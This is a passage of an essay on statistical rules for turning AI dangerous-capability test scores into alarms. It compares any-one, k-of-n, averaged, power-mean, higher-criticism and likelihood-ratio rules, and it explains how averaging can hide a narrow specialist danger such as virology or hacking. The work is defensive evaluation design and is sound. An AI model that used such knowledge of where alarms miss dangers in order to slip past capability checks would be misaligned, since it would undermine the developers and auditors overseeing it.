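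If an AI developer treated disagreement the same way, it might dismiss a high virology score because of a low hacking score, even though the high score was the result it was looking for. To check the virology score, the developer would need a second virology test, such as the retest with new questions described earlier. That retest works like a 2oo2 vote within one domain.

Some plants use voting when a danger could arise in different places. Torres-Echeverria cites guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that mentions requiring two votes from a large number of sensors in such cases. This can work if the sensors are close enough together for at least two to detect the same problem. With one sensor in each location, the rule would have the same weakness as the 2-of-8 alarm. An AI developer that wanted to require two votes would similarly need at least two tests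 that respond to each danger.

The case for requiring agreement is stronger when a danger depends on a combination of abilities. To spread across the internet without human help, for example, a model might need to be able both to break into computers and to work unattended for long periods. An alarm for this danger could require both indicators to cross their thresholds, much as a reactor can combine a low water level with a mismatch between steam and water flow. If the indicators are independent, this pair would cause a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, and it would detect a model that raised both indicators by 3 about 83% of the time.

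This is different from requiring any two of eight. Eight indicators form 28 pairs, and most pairs may combine unrelated abilities. High scores in nuclear weapons and manipulation would trigger a 2-of-8 alarm even if the combination posed no special danger. The developer would do better to name the pairs that matter and keep separate alarms for abilities that are dangerous on their own.

Even a well-chosen pair of indicators can miss a danger if people can supply the ability the model lacks. A model that can design a virus but can't do laboratory work may still be dangerous if its user has laboratory experience. Requiring both abilities to trigger the alarm would make sense only if the developer were confident that no likely attacker had the one the model lacked.

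It isn't always obvious whether two AI tests measure the same thing. The two biology studies mentioned earlier tested different tasks, writing a virus-recovery protocol and doing laboratory work, though they may seem to measure the same danger. The weaker laboratory result doesn't show that the protocol result was a mistake. An alarm that required both tests to indicate danger could miss a model that is dangerous to give to an experienced laboratory worker.

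## Alarms that fire when an average crosses a threshold

The averaged-score rule uses the indicators' full readings instead of counting how many cross a threshold, so eight moderately high scores can together trigger the alarm when one very high score may not.

### Turning test scores into one number

Test scores come in different units, so the developer first has to put them on a common scale. The usual method is to subtract the average score of harmless models and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose harmless models average 30% on a virology test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that scores 40% then gets a reading of 2. If harmless models solve 12 hacking exercises on average, with a standard deviation of 4, a model that solves 14 gets a reading of 0.5. The developer also has to reverse the sign of any measure where a low number is the worrying one, such as how often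 a model refuses harmful requests.

The developer then averages the n readings and compares the mean with one threshold. The right threshold depends on how much the mean varies among harmless models. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum of independent readings equals the sum of their variances, so the sum of eight readings, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of √8. Dividing the sum by 8 gives the mean, which has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. A threshold of 1.645 × 0.354, or 0.58, therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

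This method works only if every model takes every test. The research group Epoch AI needed a different one for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, because few models have taken all of them. It uses item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. In the standard version of the theory,

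expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when a(C − D) is 1, and 88% when a(C − D) is 2. Software then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI explains that it chose the units for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and that the scale has no maximum. Although the index is calculated differently, it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a simple mean.

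### Less noise and fewer decisive mistakes

With n independent indicators, the standard deviation of the mean is 1/√n. Chance errors partly cancel because some readings are too high and others too low, but a rise that all the indicators share doesn't cancel. In the eight-domain example, the broad danger raises every reading by 1. Among harmless models, that is one standard deviation for a single indicator but 2.8 standard deviations for the mean of eight. The noise shrinks this quickly only if the errors are independent.

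Averaging also limits the effect of one faulty test. Suppose leaked questions give a harmless model a virology reading of 2. An any-one alarm with thresholds of 1.645 is certain to fire, but the mean rises by only 0.25, and the averaged-score alarm fires 16% of the time. Averaging protects less well against larger errors. A mistaken reading of 4 sets off the averaged-score alarm 40% of the time, and a large enough error can set it off almost by itself.

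A correct virology reading of 4 moves the mean exactly as much as a wrong one, so averaging limits the effect of both. The alarm would fire for only 40% of models with that reading and nothing unusual elsewhere, even though a harmless model would reach 4 in virology about once in 30,000 assessments.

### Dilution

The narrow danger raises one reading by 3 and does not change the other seven. The mean rises by 3/8, or 0.375, about the same as its noise of 0.354, so the averaged-score alarm misses this danger about seven times in ten. The reading would have to rise by 8.5 for the alarm to detect the danger as often as the affected indicator alone detects a rise of 3 with a threshold of 1.645.

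More tests make this worse. Each new indicator reduces the noise, but it reduces the effect of the narrow danger even faster:

| Indicators | Noise in the mean | Rise of 1 in every indicator, as a multiple of the noise | Rise of 3 in one indicator, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.4 |

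A danger that raises m of n indicators by d moves the mean by md/n, which is md/√n times the noise in the mean. A developer with 50 indicators could notice a tiny improvement across all of them but miss a large jump in virology alone. Adding indicators causes too many false alarms under an any-one rule and too little sensitivity to any single domain under an averaged-score rule.

Unequal weights help if the developer knows where to expect trouble. If virology gets half the total weight and the other seven domains share the rest, a 3-point rise in virology moves the average by 2.8 times the noise, compared with 1.1 times with equal weights. But the same rise in any other domain then moves it by only 0.4 times the noise, so the alarm is more likely to miss a rise in the domains that the developer considered less important.

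### Compensation

So far the unaffected readings have averaged zero. If they are below zero, they offset the high one. Decision theorists call it compensation when a high score on one measure and a low score on another offset each other. Consider a model trained mainly on biological sequences, with a reading of 5 in biological weapons and −0.8 in each of the other seven domains. Its mean is (5 − 5.6)/8, or −0.075, so the averaged-score rule ranks it as slightly less dangerous than a typical harmless model, even though being bad at hacking does not reduce the biological danger.

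Counting every negative reading as zero does not make the alarm fire for the biology model. The change raises the model's mean to 0.63, above the old threshold of 0.58, but it also raises the means of harmless models, whose negative readings become zero too. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% then requires a threshold of about 0.77. Negative readings no longer cancel high ones (compensation), but averaging a few high readings with many low ones still produces a low mean (dilution).

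As with voting, letting a high score offset a low one makes sense when the tests measure the same skill. If a model scores 2.5 on one virology test and −0.5 on another that is equally good, the mean of 1 is a better estimate of its skill than either score.

### A real average of ten abilities

The best-known averaged score of this kind measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from more than a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, so a system that masters all ten gets 100%.

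They applied the measure to GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Each ability here has its own scale from 0% to 100%:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
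| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Mean** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total more than doubled while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 of the 100 points by scoring 90% on speed, even if it retained nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that the total "could be misleading", because a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory storage, and recommended publishing the whole profile.

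The scores being averaged can also be averages themselves. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing combines full marks for speech recognition with zero for rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing the sounds of words. An AI developer that averages several biology tests into one indicator, and then averages that with indicators for seven other domains, dilutes an unusual test result twice.

When an average is used as an alarm, the main worry is that low scores in some areas will hide a high score in another, whereas for a measure of general intelligence it is the reverse. GPT-5, for example, scored only 57% overall even though it had already reached 100% in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the most dangerous abilities separately from AGI. They define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry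 out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and note that such systems could arrive before AGI. A low AGI score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

### The power mean

The ordinary average and the maximum belong to one family of formulas. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses this family, the power means, to make the AGI score stricter about gaps. For scores x₁ to xₙ and an exponent p,

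power mean = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary mean. Lower exponents give low scores more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so mathematicians use its limit there, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores). At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score. Higher exponents give high scores more influence. As p rises, the result approaches the highest score, because raising the scores to a large power makes the highest one much larger than the rest.

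Fourati considers only exponents from −1 to 1, because the aim is to measure balance. Averaging the results over that range gives GPT-5 24% instead of nearly 60%, and GPT-4 7% instead of 27%. These figures depend partly on how the formula treats zeros. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%.

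An alarm calls for exponents above 1. Suppose two models take tests in eight dangerous domains, each scored from 0 to 100. A specialist scores 90 in virology and 20 in everything else, while a generalist scores 40 throughout. Here are their power means, along with GPT-5's for the ten abilities:

| Exponent | Specialist | Generalist | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 22 | 40 | 0 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 24 | 40 | 0 |
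| 1 (ordinary mean) | 29 | 40 | 57 |
| 2 | 37 | 40 | 65 |
| 4 | 54 | 40 | 75 |
| 10 | 73 | 40 | 87 |
| Infinity (maximum) | 90 | 40 | 100 |

The ordinary mean ranks the generalist as more dangerous, but the order reverses once the exponent passes a value between 2 and 3. With a threshold of 50 on the ordinary mean, the specialist could never set off the alarm, because even a perfect virology score would bring its mean to only 30. With an exponent of 4 and the same threshold, a virology score of 84 would be enough. A score of 50 in every domain would also set off the alarm, so it could still respond to a broad rise.

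As the exponent grows toward infinity, the power-mean rule becomes the any-one rule, as long as all the indicators share one scale and one threshold. It takes on the any-one rule's problems as well as its strengths, so the developer has to raise the threshold as the exponent rises.

A low exponent can suit a danger that requires several abilities at once, such as a model spreading across the internet by itself. If the model scores 90 at breaking into computers but 10 at working unattended, the ordinary mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 18. The harmonic mean is the better guide to this danger. A low exponent would be a serious mistake in an alarm that also covers biological weapons.

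A power mean also requires scores that can't be negative. With an exponent of 2, a reading of −3 becomes 9, so an unusually weak result would count as a sign of danger. A developer would have to set negative standardised readings to zero first, or use percentage scores instead.

### The case for a general average

Supporters of averaged scores can reply that an average should warn of general progress, and does so better than any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind Epoch's index, links easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both, so the scale can continue after the easy ones have saturated. The models' estimated abilities rise in roughly a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use release dates. This is some evidence that the index measures something real, and it makes departures from the trend easier to notice.

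An average is also steadier than the highest reading. In the eight-domain example, the average typically changes by about 0.5 from one harmless model to the next, while the highest reading changes by about 0.86. A developer who watches the average is less likely to reverse a decision because of one lucky test.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability, including Epoch's index, and found a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Anthropic watches its own version of the index, based on internal benchmarks, for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. This is reasonable because many of Anthropic's separate tests of research ability have saturated, and faster research should eventually improve models in general.

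Whether such an alarm fires can depend on which benchmarks are averaged. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates that put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index. On Anthropic's version, the same model jumped above the trend, though later models suggest the jump was a one-time event. An alarm for models well above the trend might have fired with one set of benchmarks but not the other.

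Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also contains a clear example of a difference that a general index leaves out. One of its hacking tests gives a model 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks:

| Model | Anthropic's capability index | 95% interval | Working Firefox attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 | 88.4% |
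| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 98.0% |

Opus 5 has a slightly higher index than Mythos 5 but produced far fewer working attacks. Anthropic estimated the index's intervals by recalculating it 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals overlap so much that the index can't reliably rank the three models, while the Firefox test separates them easily. Anthropic doesn't use the index to judge hacking ability, and the card reports several cyber tests separately. A developer that relied on the index alone would have had no reason to treat Mythos 5 as more dangerous at hacking.

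These three are general-purpose models, and the problem should be greater for specialists. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, used Epoch's index to judge how far the models in published studies were behind the best available. It acknowledges that any single index reduces a model's many abilities to one number. But only 11 of the 12,668 entries in one of its main analyses were coding specialists, and none was a model adapted for medicine, law or education, so this probably did little harm there. An alarm has to cover specialists even if they are rare, because one of them could be the model that should set it off.

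Separate indices for each field recover some of the lost detail. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* includes one for cybersecurity, which draws on benchmarks that the general index leaves out. These indices can show a sudden jump or a model that is unusually strong in one field, but not whether one field is steadily improving faster than the others, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

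Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) face a similar choice in *Frontier AI Auditing* when deciding which systems outside auditors should examine. They define frontier AI by performance on a broad set of general benchmarks, but warn that some systems, such as those trained on certain kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area "despite scoring poorly on general capability benchmarks". They suggest that audits could have several thresholds, one for general ability and others for specific areas of risk. Crossing any one of them would be enough to trigger an audit. That would be an any-one rule with the general average as one of its indicators.

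## How the three rules compare on narrow and broad dangers

With every indicator's threshold at 1.645, the any-one rule detects more dangers of both kinds than the averaged-score rule in the eight-domain example. But it fires for 34% of harmless models, while the averaged-score rule fires for 5%. An alarm that fired at random for 34% of models would detect 34% of all dangers. Setting every rule to the same false-alarm rate removes the advantage a rule gets from simply firing more often, and the developer does the same amount of wasted follow-up work under each rule.

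### Setting all three rules to 5%

The any-one rule needs a threshold of 2.49 on each indicator to keep the false-alarm rate at 5% (the Šidák correction). A narrow danger, which raises one reading by 3, leaves the affected indicator below that threshold 30.5% of the time. The other seven all stay below it 95.6% of the time. The alarm misses the danger only when both happen, which has a probability of 0.305 × 0.956, or 29%, so it detects 71% of narrow dangers. A broad danger, which raises every reading by 1, gives each indicator a 6.8% chance of crossing the threshold, so the alarm detects 1 − 0.932⁸, or 43%, of broad dangers.

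The 2-of-8 rule has a 5% false-alarm rate, by the binomial formula, when each indicator misfires 4.64% of the time, which puts the thresholds at 1.68. This is only slightly above 1.645, so detection drops only from 28% to 26% for the narrow danger and from 66% to 63% for the broad one.

The averaged-score rule sounds the alarm when the mean exceeds 0.58, which is 1.645 times the noise in the mean. A narrow danger raises the mean by 1.06 times the noise, so the alarm sounds only if chance raises it by another 0.58 times the noise, which happens 28% of the time. A broad danger raises the mean by 2.83 times the noise, so the alarm misses it only if chance lowers the mean by more than 1.18 times the noise. The detection rate for broad dangers is therefore 88%.

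| Rule, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Narrow danger detected | Broad danger detected | Rise in one domain needed for 80% detection | Rise in all eight domains needed for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 71% | 43% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 2-of-8 | 26% | 63% | impossible | 1.2 |
| Averaged-score | 28% | 88% | 7.0 | 0.9 |

For a danger in one domain, the 2-of-8 rule can't detect more than 28%, however large the rise.

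A stricter false-alarm rate doesn't change which rule detects more of each type of danger. At a 1% rate, the any-one rule detects 50% of narrow dangers and the averaged-score rule detects 10%. For broad dangers, the any-one rule detects 16% and the averaged-score rule detects 69%.

The 2-of-8 rule does worse than the average on both dangers, but most real dangers probably fall somewhere between one domain and all eight. Suppose a danger raises several readings by 2 each:

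| Domains affected | Any-one | 2-of-8 | Averaged-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 19% | 17% |
| 2 | 55% | 51% | 41% |
| 3 | 69% | 74% | 68% |
| 4 | 78% | 87% | 88% |

The any-one rule performs best when the danger affects one or two domains. The 2-of-8 rule is best at three domains, though only by a small margin, and the averaged score is best at four or more.

### Sparse and dense signals

Statisticians have studied this choice for much larger numbers of measurements. A geneticist might test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants to see whether any is linked to a disease. The signal is sparse if only a few variants matter and dense if many do. A narrow danger is a sparse signal, and a broad danger is a dense one.

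The "max test" raises the alarm when the highest reading is high enough, so it is the any-one rule with equal thresholds. The usual alternative adds up all the readings or their squares. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) compared the max test with the sum of squares, the basis of analysis of variance. To be detected by the sum of squares, a single signal among p readings must raise its reading by an amount on the order of p^(1/4), but the max test needs a rise of only about √(2 ln p). With a million readings, those rises are about 32 and 5.3.

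Arias-Castro and colleagues show that, with p readings, the sum of squares is essentially the best test when more than about √p of them carry a signal, and the maximum is essentially the best when fewer than about p^(1/4) do. For a million readings, the sum is best above about 1,000 signals and the maximum below about 32.

A sum of squares, unlike an average, depends on the total of the squared rises. That total is 9 for the narrow danger and 8 for the broad one, so the rule detects them at similar rates, 53% for narrow dangers and 48% for broad ones in the eight-domain example. Like a power mean with an exponent of 2, it also counts unusually low readings as evidence of danger. An AI developer who is looking for a broad rise does better with the plain average.

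### Higher criticism

Between 32 and 1,000 signals in a million, neither the maximum nor the sum is best. A method called higher criticism was designed for this range. It began with a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. In the story, the result is about −0.4, so the tests as a whole give no evidence of a real effect.

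Tukey's score uses one significance level. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, calculated it at every level up to a chosen limit, often 50%, and took the highest result. If n readings are sorted from highest to lowest, and p₍ₖ₎ is the probability that a harmless reading would be at least as high as the k-th, the statistic is

higher criticism = the largest value, over k, of √n × (k/n − p₍ₖ₎) / √(p₍ₖ₎(1 − p₍ₖ₎))

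One of their examples is an attack with a biological weapon. Early on, a few clinics in a region might see slightly more patients with a certain symptom, but no clinic would have an alarming number, and health officials wouldn't know which clinics to watch.

Counting can work better here than the maximum or the average. Suppose 1,000 of a million readings have risen by 2. In a set this large, harmless readings often reach nearly 5 by chance, so few of the affected ones stand out. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the max test detects the danger only 39% of the time, and the average detects it 64% of the time. But about 32 harmless readings should exceed 4, and the danger adds about 23 more, so an alarm that fires when at least 42 readings exceed 4 would detect the danger 96% of the time. Higher criticism looks for this kind of excess without requiring anyone to choose the cutoff of 4 in advance.

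Donoho and Jin proved that when signals are sparse and equally strong, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, given enough readings. It beats the maximum when the number of signals among n readings is between about n^(1/4) and n^(1/2). With fewer signals, the two perform equally well.

The assumption of equal strength matters a great deal. In *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, Li and Fithian (2020) let the strengths vary, as they usually do in practice. If strong signals are at least as common as a normal curve would imply, the max test is as good as higher criticism for all sparse signals, because a few will be strong enough to stand out. In their simulations with 50,000 readings, when higher criticism beat the max test, the signals were usually dense enough for a sum of squares to do even better.

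With eight indicators, higher criticism turns into a short list of k-of-n rules. A threshold of 4.63 on the statistic gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, close to the 4.65 that Zhang, Jin and Wu (2017), in *Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases*, calculated for ten readings. If k can be at most half the number of indicators, the alarm fires when any of these is true:

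- the highest reading is above 2.55
- the second-highest is above 2.05
- the third-highest is above 1.72
- the fourth-highest is above 1.45

The first condition is nearly the any-one rule, whose threshold is 2.49. This alarm detects 71% of narrow dangers, the same as the any-one rule to the nearest percent, and 57% of broad dangers, compared with 43% for the any-one rule. A developer could write the four thresholds into a policy without mentioning higher criticism.

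One common variant would be a bad choice for this purpose. It leaves out the terms where p₍ₖ₎ is below 1/n, because with many readings, a single reading that is high by chance can dominate the statistic. With eight indicators, 1/n is 0.125, which corresponds to a reading of just 1.15. A virology reading of 10 would then count the same as any other reading above 1.15, and could never set off the alarm alone. Zhang and colleagues found that this variant performs poorly when there are few signals, and suggest that small sets of readings may not need the restriction.

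The Berk-Jones statistic measures the excess using likelihoods instead of higher criticism's normal approximation. Li and Siegmund, in *Higher criticism* (2014), found that it detects sparse signals better over a broad range of sample sizes. Zhang and colleagues agree that it is more dependable across different patterns, but found higher criticism better when very few readings carry a signal. They also found that higher criticism's performance depends more on the number of signals than on their share of the readings. This favours higher criticism for narrow dangers.

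### Combining a maximum with a sum

A more direct solution, used by Li and Fithian, is to run both the max test and the sum-of-squares test, give each half of the allowed false-alarm rate, and raise the alarm if either test does. In their simulations, this hybrid did about as well as higher criticism, or better, whether the signals were sparse or dense.

An AI developer could do the same with the average in place of the sum of squares. If each part of the alarm is allowed a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it fires when any reading exceeds 2.73 or the mean exceeds 0.69:

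| Rule, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% | Narrow danger detected | Broad danger detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 71% | 43% |
| Higher criticism | 71% | 57% |
| Any-one or average, 2.5% each | 65% | 82% |
| Averaged-score | 28% | 88% |

The combined alarm is about six percentage points worse than the any-one rule on narrow dangers and six points worse than the averaged-score rule on broad ones. That is a small loss for a developer who doesn't know which kind to expect, but one who worries almost entirely about narrow dangers would be better off with the any-one rule or higher criticism.

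Some newer tests combine the two results instead of letting either one trigger the alarm. Chen, Liang and Feng (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables*, calculate how often harmless data would produce a maximum at least as high, do the same for the sum, and multiply the two probabilities. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises the alarm when the product is below about 0.0087. If both probabilities are 9%, the product is 0.0081 and the alarm fires, though neither result would trigger it alone.

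This works only if the maximum and the sum are independent. The highest reading is part of the sum, but one term hardly affects a sum of thousands. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, prove that for sums of squares the dependence between the two fades as the number of readings grows, even if the readings are somewhat correlated.

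Among harmless models, both parts of the "any-one or average" alarm fire together 0.4% of the time, about seven times as often as they would if they were independent. A developer who multiplied the probabilities and used the published threshold would therefore get more than 5% false alarms. The version that fires on either result is safer, because overlap between the two parts can only lower its total false-alarm rate, which is 4.6%.

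### What the theorems can tell a developer with eight indicators

The exact calculations for eight indicators agree with the theory for large numbers of indicators about which rule suits which danger, but the theory's formulas are much less reliable for small numbers. With eight readings, the maximum detects a narrow danger 71% of the time and a sum of squares 53%, even though the formulas suggest that the sum of squares needs a smaller rise (p^(1/4) is 1.7, while √(2 ln p) for the maximum is 2.0). The formulas describe how the required rise grows with the number of readings but leave out constants, which hardly matter for a million readings but can reverse the order for eight.

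Choosing a threshold from the theory would be worse. For large n, the higher criticism statistic for harmless data is about √(2 ln ln n), which is 1.21 for eight readings. A developer who set the threshold at 1.21 instead of the correct 4.63 would get false alarms from at least 28% of harmless models, because the highest reading alone would set off the alarm that often.

Donoho and Jin warn that detecting a signal near the limit of what is detectable can take an enormous number of readings. They give an example equivalent to ten billion readings, of which 100,000 have risen by 1.5. Their theorem guarantees that higher criticism will detect a signal of this kind once n is large enough. But at ten billion readings, the expected excess is only 2.29 standard deviations, below the 2.50 that the formula gives for harmless data.

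A developer with eight indicators doesn't need these approximations, because a computer can simulate a million harmless models in seconds and set any rule's threshold from the results. The theory is more useful for suggesting which rules to try. The simulation has to include any correlation between the indicators. Li and Fithian warn that even slight correlations can cause far too many false alarms under higher criticism, while the max test is fairly robust to them.

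### The best rule when the error rates are known

The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more probable that reading is when the danger is present than when it is absent. Ratios from independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add. If the developer knows how each indicator behaves with and without the danger, the best rule is to add up the log-likelihood ratios and raise the alarm when the total crosses a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule detects the danger more often at the same false-alarm rate.

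In the eight-domain example, a reading x from an indicator that the danger raises by d has a log-likelihood ratio of

dx − d²/2

A virology reading of 2.4 with an expected rise of 3 adds 7.2 − 4.5 = 2.7 to the log odds of danger, which multiplies the odds by about 15. If the danger doesn't affect an indicator, that indicator's expected rise, d, is zero, so its reading adds nothing.

For the broad danger, d is 1 for every indicator and the total is x₁ + … + x₈ − 4. This total depends only on the mean of the indicators, so no rule can exceed the averaged-score rule's 88% detection rate. If the danger raises some indicators more than others, the best rule is an average weighted by the size of each rise. If the developer knows that the danger is in virology, all the weight goes to the virology indicator, which detects 91% of such dangers with a threshold of 1.645.

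Sometimes the developer has only yes-or-no results. Chair and Varshney worked out the best rule for these in 1986, for sensors that report to a central computer. If indicator i has a detection rate dᵢ and a false-alarm rate fᵢ,

- a yes adds ln(dᵢ / fᵢ)
- a no adds ln((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)), which is negative

An indicator with a detection rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 5% adds 2.90 to the total for a yes and subtracts 2.36 for a no. A weaker one with rates of 60% and 20% adds 1.10 or subtracts 0.69. Suppose the strong indicator gives a yes and two weak ones give a no. The total is about 1.5, which multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5, but a majority vote would not have raised the alarm.

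When all the indicators are equally good, every yes has the same weight, and the Chair-Varshney rule becomes k-of-n. Rahaman and Khan (2017), in *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion*, give a formula for k when the danger is as likely to be present as absent and both kinds of error are equally bad. The formula gives the smallest k for which the weighted votes add up to more than zero. For indicators with a 91% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, k is 2 if there are three, which is the 2oo3 arrangement of plant safety systems, and 4 if there are eight. If each of the eight detects the danger only 26% of the time, as in the broad case, k falls to 2, because a no from such a weak indicator is little evidence that the danger is absent.

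This rule makes the best use of the votes, but the votes contain less information than the readings. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for combining sensor reports, explains that engineers accept this loss because one-bit reports save power and bandwidth. An AI developer has no such reason to throw away the scores.

The Chair-Varshney rule also assumes that the votes are independent once we know whether the danger is present. That assumption fails when a narrow danger could be in any of eight domains, because a danger in virology is a reason to expect ordinary results in the other seven. Averaged over the eight possibilities, each indicator crosses 1.645 about 16% of the time when a danger is present. A developer who put 16% into the formula would conclude that a single crossing multiplies the odds of danger by 1.4 and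 that three multiply them by 17. The correct figures are 2.4 and 6.9, so the formula gives too little weight to a single crossing and too much to agreement among indicators.

### Why developers rarely know the error rates

According to Abdelkader and colleagues, the best rule requires, among other conditions, known detection and false-alarm rates. A radio engineer can measure these by switching a transmitter on and off thousands of times and recording how often each sensor is right, but an AI developer usually can't meet this condition.

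Even the false-alarm rate is hard to estimate from a few harmless models. If one of 20 crosses the threshold, the best estimate is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. With a detection rate of 91%, a yes from that indicator could then add anywhere from 1.3 to 6.6 to the Chair-Varshney sum. Weights this uncertain could easily perform worse than equal weights.

The detection rate is harder still to measure, because it requires models that have the dangerous ability. Such models may not exist yet for the gravest dangers. A developer could train a model on virology data to see how far the indicator rises, but that model may not resemble the one that eventually causes concern. The rates also change when testers find better prompts or when new models learn to recognise the test.

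The any-one rule and the average need less information because they require an estimate of how harmless models score but not a detection rate for each indicator. The developer still has to judge whether narrow or broad dangers are more likely.

### When the danger could be in any domain

Suppose the developer expects a narrow danger with a rise of 3 but has no idea which domain it will be in. Only one of the eight possibilities can be true, so adding up all eight log-likelihood ratios would be wrong. The developer has to average the likelihood ratios themselves:

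(e^(3x₁ − 4.5) + … + e^(3x₈ − 4.5)) / 8

The exponential makes high readings count for far more than moderate ones. A reading of 3 adds about 90 to the sum inside the brackets, a reading of 2 adds 4.5 and a reading of 0 adds 0.01. Matching one reading of 3 would take 20 readings of 2, whereas in an ordinary average it would take only two readings of 1.5. The highest reading therefore usually determines the result, so the best rule is almost the same as the any-one rule and would improve on its 71% by less than one percentage point.

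The rule changes with the developer's expectations. If the developer thinks virology is four times as likely as any other domain to be the dangerous one, the virology term gets four times the weight, which has about the same effect as lowering the virology threshold by 0.46. If the expected rise is much smaller than 3, the exponential becomes flatter and the rule becomes more like an average. But a small rise in one unknown domain is very hard to detect under any rule.

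A developer who thinks narrow and broad dangers are equally likely can average the two likelihood ratios. Suppose one model has a reading of 3 in virology and 0 in the other seven domains, and another has a reading of 0.8 in all eight. The any-one rule would flag only the first model, and the averaged-score rule would flag only the second. The averaged likelihood ratio is about 6 for both, so the evidence of danger is about equally strong.

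## What happens when indicators fail together

All the formulas so far assume that the indicators' errors are independent. But AI tests often share software, graders and question writers, and they all test the same model, so one fault can make several indicators wrong at once. Even if these common-cause failures are only a small share of all failures, they can cancel most of the benefit of having many indicators.

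### Shared faults and the beta factor

Plant engineers faced this problem early, because a second shutdown valve helps little if the same corrosion jams both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say engineers now use the beta-factor model by default because an international safety standard includes it.

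The model splits each device's failure rate λ into two parts. Faults confined to one device occur at a rate of (1 − β)λ, and faults that hit every device at once occur at a rate of βλ. For a 1oo2 pair, in which either device can shut the plant down,

average probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The second term is the formula for a single device, because a fault that hits both devices leaves no spare. Suppose λτ is 0.02 and β is 5%. Without shared faults, the pair would fail with probability 0.00013. With them, independent faults contribute 0.00012 and shared faults 0.0005, so the shared 5% of faults cause about 80% of the failures.

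| Arrangement | No shared faults | β = 5% | β = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.00062 | 0.0016 |
| 1oo3 | 0.000002 | 0.00050 | 0.0015 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.00086 | 0.0018 |

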